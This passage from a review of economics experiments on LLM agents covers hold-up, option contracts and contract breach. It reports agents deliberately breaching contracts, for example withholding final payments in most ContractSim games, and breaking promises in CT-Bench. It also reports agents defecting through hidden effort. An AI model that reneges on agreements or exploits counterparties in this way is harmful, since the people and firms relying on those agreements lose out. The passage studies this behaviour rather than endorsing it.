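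No seller adapted in those games, so they could not show whether a buyer would have exploited an adapted unit. Yao and colleagues therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller had adapted and asked what they would do. No buyer exercised the renegotiable option, and none offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22 (66 where the amounts were tripled). A seller that adapted would have lost nearly all of the 8, so the sellers were right not to trust the buyers.

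The instruction to maximise profit is unlikely to have caused these results. In a further 1,152 games, Yao and colleagues removed it from half of the prompts and stopped asking any seller to estimate its revenue before deciding. Investment stayed at 100 per cent under the strict option and at zero under the renegotiable option and with no contract. However, the prompts still described each agent as a company's sales or procurement agent, and one of the two wordings still referred to payoffs as profit. An agent with a different instruction might play differently. Yang ran an experiment in which people could hire a delegate and pay it in a way that made it reject exploitative offers or avoid making them. Such arrangements appeared in only about 40 per cent of interactions, but investment was significantly higher when they did. A company could likewise tell its sales agent to refuse less than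 15 for an adapted unit, which would protect the investment if the buyer's agent knew of the instruction and believed it was final.

The comparison with people is only suggestive, because Hoppe and Schmitz's participants played for their own money through a different interface, and Yao and colleagues did not run their own human group. The large number of games is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the scenarios are mostly rewordings of one strategic problem and the agents played each scenario once per treatment and pairing. Sol took part in every game between two agents, and Opus never played against itself. All payoffs were stated exactly, so unlike in real procurement, the agents did not have to judge what an adaptation would be worth. No player met the same partner twice, so none had a reason to protect a reputation.

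The signing rule also made the strict option look easier to adopt than it would be in practice. A buyer earned 7 by signing and 0 by refusing, so signing was attractive. If refusing had led to bargaining without a contract, a profit-maximising buyer would have preferred to refuse, because it could expect to earn 10. Companies whose agents can deal without a contract would need a price between 10 and 12, or a payment for signing.

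### Testing for a remembered answer

Textbooks cover both the hold-up problem and the option contract, so a model could have answered correctly by remembering that options protect investments, without working out the payoffs. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the seller should no longer adapt under a strict option.

In half of the altered games, the option price (K) was above the cost of adapting (c) but below the buyer's value for an unadapted unit (L). In one game, c was 8, L was 14, K was 10, and an adapted unit was worth 42 (H). The buyer will pay 10 whether or not the seller adapts, so the seller gains nothing by spending 8 to adapt. A seller that adapts whenever the price covers its cost would make that mistake. Both parties signed in all 48 games of this kind, and no seller adapted.

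In the other half, the price was above the value of an unadapted unit but below the cost of adapting, as with L = 17, K = 21, c = 30 and H = 63. Adapting would secure the sale but lose the seller 9. This was a weaker test, because both parties earn nothing from a contract that leads to no adaptation and no sale, and many agents declined to sign. Only 9 games reached the adaptation decision, all with an Opus seller, and no seller adapted in any of them. When the researchers set the price high enough to make adapting profitable, every seller adapted.

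These results rule out simple recall of the textbook answer, at least in the first kind of game, where both models faced the decision. They don't show how the models reach their choices, and they apply only to the strict option. Changing the price couldn't provide a similar test for the renegotiable option, because theory predicts no investment under it at any price.

### Letting the investor name the price

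Hold-up should disappear if the investor sets the price, because it then keeps the value its investment creates. Yao and colleagues tested this with the roles changed, making the LLM agent a buyer that could invest at one of four levels and the seller a simple pricing program. In one scenario, a film studio could prepare its soundstage for a supplier's motion-capture equipment. The contract was worth 80 to the studio with no preparation and 145, 167.5 or 172.5 at the three higher levels, with each step up costing another 15. The studio does best at the second of these three levels, where the contract is worth 137.5 after the cost of preparation.

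When the program set the price, it left the agent only 0.5 however much the agent invested, so the agent's best choice was to invest nothing. When the agent set the price, the program accepted anything from 0.5 upwards, so the agent could keep almost all of the 137.5. Opus and Sol chose the best level in all 768 of their decisions, half of them under each rule. The program's behaviour followed from the stated rules, so the agents did not have to predict how another LLM agent would respond.

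Smaller models could not always use this power. Given only the rules, GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 88.9 out of an attainable 137.0 when it set the price, mostly by offering far more than the program required. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 31.8. When the researchers stated what the program would accept, Luna's loss fell to 37.2 and Haiku's to 5.1. A contract that gives the investor control of the price is therefore worth much less to an investor whose agent bargains badly.

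Among people, the buyer may also resent the price. *Noncontractible Investments and Reference Points* (Hart, 2011) models a seller that invests in quality and then chooses the price, and a buyer that, if aggrieved, can retaliate by cooperating less in ways the contract doesn't cover. In the adaptation game, the seller would ask 22 for an adapted unit, but the buyer would feel entitled to pay 10, the price of an unadapted one. If retaliation costs the seller a quarter of that difference, or 3, the seller earns 22 − 3 − 8 = 11 after paying 8 to adapt. It would earn 10 without adapting, so it still adapts. If retaliation costs half the difference, the seller would earn only 8 by adapting, so it doesn't. A price cap reduces the resentment, but a cap that is too low removes the reason to invest. The pricing program that faced Opus and Sol couldn't retaliate, and the agents in the contract games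 could do so only by refusing a sale.

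## Whether AI agents keep agreements, and what enforcement adds

A contract protects an investment only if the parties carry it out. In Yao and colleagues' option-contract experiment, the game made every agreed payment automatically. Outside such a game, an agent can sign a contract, take the benefits and then not pay.

### Breach in a catering contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a test of how LLM agents behave after signing a contract. A customer's agent and a caterer's agent negotiate prices, weekly deliveries and payments in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. The contract then runs for 11 weeks, with six payment weeks alternating with five production weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices change and some ingredients spoil or never arrive. The two sides cannot exchange messages or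 renegotiate after signing. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, instructed to maximise their own utility or profit.

To study performance separately from negotiation, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts themselves and ran 4,860 games against programmed partners. They used three programs:

- The rational complier follows the most profitable plan that keeps the contract with a probability of at least 95 per cent.
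- The rational exploiter pays nothing as a customer and produces nothing as a supplier.
- The rational conditional complier acts like the complier until its partner breaches, and then stops paying or delivering.

The table gives the share of games in which each agent breached first against a conditional complier.

| Agent | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
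| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 2.8% |

Sol typically withheld the last payment once the caterer had delivered everything. A conditional complier acting as the caterer can't punish that breach, because it has nothing left to withhold. As customers, Sol averaged a utility of 366 and the conditional complier averaged 344.

Some of the breaches were mistakes or bad luck. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6 per cent of suppliers'. The difficulty of the contracts does not explain the pattern of breaches, since the agents breached about as often when a careful player had a 95 per cent chance of fulfilling the contract as when it had a 55 per cent chance.

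The timing of payments can also affect whether agents keep agreements. In one game, an Opus supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. In one of the contracts, for example, the customer pays $130 of the $180 total before the second of five deliveries. Ingredients for the last four deliveries cost about $96 at average prices, but the supplier will receive only $50 more, so it should stop if it cares only about profit. Sajja and colleagues generated the contracts by maximising the two sides' combined gain, assuming both would comply, so nothing ensured that payments matched deliveries. Real contracts that match the two more closely would probably give suppliers less reason to stop.

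All of this is breach rather than hold-up in the strict sense, because the contracts fixed every price, quantity and payment date, leaving nothing to bargain over.

The prospect of breach can still deter investment. Suppose a court could verify adaptation in the adaptation game, and the contract requires the buyer to pay 11 in instalments, the last after delivery. If the last instalment is 4 and the seller expects the buyer to withhold it, the seller would receive 7 for work that costs 8, so it doesn't adapt. If the last instalment is only 2, the seller would receive 9 and still gain 1, so it signs. More generally, Sajja and colleagues argue that an expected breach deters a partner from signing only if it would leave that partner worse off than no deal. Small breaches at the end of a contract can therefore persist even between parties that expect them.

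### What instructions change

Sajja and colleagues then added a line to the agents' instructions, telling some to avoid breaching the contract unless the other side breached first, and others that they were in a repeated game and might lose future contracts. Breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. With both lines, customers' utility fell towards that of the conditional complier, and suppliers' fell well below it. Most of the customers' advantage had therefore come from breaching, while the suppliers seem to have complied less efficiently than the conditional complier did.

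No later contract actually followed, so the agents were responding to a sentence about the future and not to experience of it. But the sentence was good advice. If a breach ends all later dealings, a player does better to comply when the weight δ that it puts on each next contract, relative to the present one, satisfies

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where R is its payoff when both comply, T its payoff from breaching against a partner that complies, and P its payoff when neither performs. With the averages for Sol as a customer, T is 366, R is 344 and P is 200, so the threshold is about 0.13. Even a modest prospect of further business outweighs the last payment, provided that the customer cannot simply move on to another caterer.

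The agents were better at protecting themselves. When the exploiter breached first, they stopped performing in at least 89 per cent of games. Some reacted slowly, and Opus lost an average of 19.6 as a supplier, while the conditional complier lost nothing.

### What a binding contract adds

Instructions help only if an agent's principal wants it to comply, whereas a binding contract does not depend on the principal's wishes. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested such contracts in the board game CT-Bench. They name hold-up as a motive, because one agent often has to make sacrifices early for benefits that arrive later.

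In one game, two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board. Each move uses up a chip in the colour of the square, and each player starts with two green chips and otherwise only chips of its own colour. A player earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left if it reaches the far corner, and nothing if it doesn't. The players can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces these promises. The six models tested failed to keep an average of 32 per cent of them when the time came, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. These figures include cases where the player had run out of the right chips.

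The game comes close to hold-up. A player that has spent chips on a route through its partner's colour can't recover them, and the route is useless without that partner. It would be hold-up if the partner then demanded a better deal for the chip it had promised. Wyse and colleagues counted broken promises, not new demands, so their results mostly concern breach.

In other games, the players could agree on a contract before the first move. Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds:

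- A coded trading contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. The program transfers the chip when the other player moves there, and a player that cannot supply it immediately scores zero.
- A natural-language trading contract is the negotiation transcript itself. Before each move, another model reads the transcript and decides whether the agreement covers the move. If it does, the program transfers the chip.
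- A coded points contract makes a player hand over up to 20 of its points when it reaches the goal.

On the boards where each player needed two chips from the other, without a contract both players finished in 61 per cent of games, compared with 79 per cent under the coded trading contract and 46 per cent under the natural-language one.

Weak enforcement probably doesn't explain why a binding contract did worse than none, since Wyse and colleagues report that the judging model was highly accurate. Both trading contracts covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed four between them, so they still had to trade afterwards. They agreed on only 0.7 further promises per game under the natural-language contract, against 1.4 under the coded one. They also cited the contract as a reason for 94 per cent of the trades they refused under the natural-language contract, compared with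 74 per cent under the coded one. The models seem to have treated the contract as complete, even though it didn't cover all the squares they needed.

Bargaining position also mattered. On the boards where Red could finish alone and Blue could not, the coded trading contract raised Blue's average reward by 68 per cent but did not significantly change Red's. Red therefore had little reason to sign, like a buyer that turns down an option at 15 because it can get an unadapted unit for almost nothing.

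The models all date from 2025, and each played only against a copy of itself, mostly once per board. Newer models might use the natural-language contract better, and copies of one model may agree more easily than different models do. Wyse and colleagues also did not test a written contract without enforcement, so some of the rise from 61 to 79 per cent may come from agreeing on a plan rather than from the game enforcing it.

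### States a contract cannot tell apart

CT-Bench is a favourable case for enforcement because the program can monitor every move. Suppose instead that adapting the unit adds 12 to its value in half of all cases and only 4 in the rest. The parties can tell which case has arisen, but a court cannot. A contract that always requires adaptation gains 4 half the time and loses 4 half the time, so on average it gains nothing, the same as a contract that never requires it. Adapting only when it is worthwhile would gain 2 on average.

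Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, call such a group of states an incontractible cell. The contract has to treat all the states in it alike, although no single set of actions is best in every one. They measure the resulting loss by the cooperation gap,

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)].

M is the contract or other mechanism, and ω is the state of the world. W* is the highest total payoff possible in that state, and W(M, ω) is the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own action. The main theorem is that the gap between these two totals is positive under every mechanism that meets the paper's assumption.

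The theorem's assumption is close to its conclusion. It requires that, with positive probability, a state arises in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. In that state, the best equilibrium must fall short of the best outcome. An incontractible cell does not by itself satisfy the assumption, because a contract can leave the decision to a party with the right incentives. In the example above, a seller that kept the unit's whole value would adapt only when it was worthwhile.

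Huang and colleagues give their more informative argument in an appendix, where they derive the assumption from unverifiable behaviour. If an agent gains by defecting, and its defection leaves exactly the same evidence as the best action would, then any fine or bonus that depends on the evidence is the same in both cases, so the agent still gains by defecting. This applies to a seller whose adaptation no court can verify, but not to the strict option contract, because the buyer's decision to purchase gives the court evidence it would otherwise lack. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related objection from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1999 that parties able to rule out renegotiation can often do as well as if they had described every state.

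### The hidden-effort experiment

Huang and colleagues also tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort. Each player chooses whether to cooperate and whether to put in high or low effort, but a contract can refer only to cooperation. The agents negotiated a contract in words, and in one treatment a separate model turned it into a program that could impose fines, transfer points or change a player's action. The table shows how often the two players reached the best joint outcome, in which both cooperate with high effort.

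| Agent's instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Coded contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| No stated goal | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise the joint payoff | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Under coded contracts, selfish and prosocial agents differed by about 60 percentage points. In a version without hidden effort, the difference was 16 points and not statistically significant. This supports the view that hidden effort caused most of the failure.

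The loss in payoffs was smaller than the 38.9 per cent figure implies, because that figure counts every outcome except the best one as a failure. With one set of payoffs that fits Huang and colleagues' formula, two cooperating players earn 10 each if both make a high effort and 6 each if neither does. If only one does, it earns 7 and the other earns 12. Once a contract forces both to cooperate, each player earns more by slacking if the other works, and more by working if the other slacks. In the best equilibrium, therefore, one works and the other slacks, and together they earn 19 out of a possible 20. In the experiment, selfish agents under coded contracts earned 63 per cent of what prosocial agents earned without a contract, so they did much worse than the theory requires.

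The row for agents with no stated goal is surprising because they rarely reached the best outcome without a contract but usually did with one that nobody enforced. An example prompt from that treatment tells the agent to honour its commitment, so part of the effect may be obedience. Together with ContractSim, the result suggests that whether today's models keep a promise depends heavily on what their principals tell them to do.

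The game involves moral hazard rather than hold-up in the strict sense, because the players act at the same time, neither sees the other's effort, and they do not bargain afterwards. As in hold-up, one side cannot prove what the other did.

### Prosocial agents as a remedy

Huang and colleagues conclude that designers should build agents that care about others' welfare. They model such an agent as one that maximises

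u + λW,

where u is its own payoff, W is the total payoff of all the agents and λ is its degree of prosociality. The near-perfect scores in the table are weaker support than they look. The prompt listed the payoffs and told the agents to maximise the total, so a model only had to find the largest sum.

Under the formula, a seller in the adaptation game with λ above 2 adapts even if it expects a price of 1, because adapting costs it 8 but adds 4 to the total. The price doesn't change the total, so a buyer with the same λ still offers 1, and the seller loses 7. This kind of prosociality leads the seller to invest but doesn't protect it from hold-up, and a company would hesitate to send such an agent to negotiate. The seller needs a buyer that cares how the two divide the value, as many of the people in the hold-up experiments did.

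Huang and colleagues prove that every agent gains from prosocial play in a strict social dilemma, where each prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The adaptation game at a price of 1 does not meet that condition. Huang and colleagues also accept that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones. In a second experiment, five agents fished from a shared lake for up to 12 months. The most they could sustainably catch was 600 when the fish regrew at a fixed rate. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120, but a single selfish agent could make the stock collapse. Prosocial agents would therefore need a way to recognise one another. Huang and colleagues suggest inspecting source code, which has the difficulties described earlier.

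### Whether cheap drafting fills the gaps

Some contracts are incomplete only because nobody found it worthwhile to write more clauses, and AI agents might change that. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents may greatly reduce the cost of reaching agreements. Wyse and colleagues say this would allow highly efficient and bespoke deals. Cheaper drafting could help where the missing clause concerns something everyone can check, such as a late delivery, but it would not help a seller whose adaptation no court can verify.

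Agents reach agreements easily. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents over a quantity and a payment, and 98.9 per cent ended in a deal. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, though extra rounds use few resources. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

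ContractSim gives a more direct test, because its agents could add any clause they liked. They reached 159 agreements in 162 negotiations, but none included a contingency clause, such as one that lets the caterer make up a shortfall the following week. Sajja and colleagues calculated that when supplies were uncertain, contracts with such clauses could have given both sides more at the same level of reliability. In the hardest setting, only three of the nine model pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides on average, and a simple program that gradually lowered its demands did better.

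When the prompt suggested contingency clauses, the agents added them, but the contracts became hardly more complete or easier to fulfil. There may have been little room for improvement, because contracts without these clauses already averaged 93.8 per cent for completeness, which Sajja and colleagues measure as the share of a contract's term that a careful supplier gets through before a breach. They had also told the agents to state every price, quantity and payment. Still, the results give no sign that agents will write more complete contracts just because writing now takes little effort.

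The fishing experiment supports the same conclusion. When the fish regrew at a known rate, the agents could have written a simple catch limit that would have been enough. Many set the limit far too low, and the total catch under coded contracts was about 28 lower than with no contract. Huang and colleagues found that the agents revised a clearly inefficient contract in only 12.2 per cent of the rounds in which one was in force. Agents that rarely renegotiate would be good partners for an investor with a sound contract, but they would be slow to correct a bad one.
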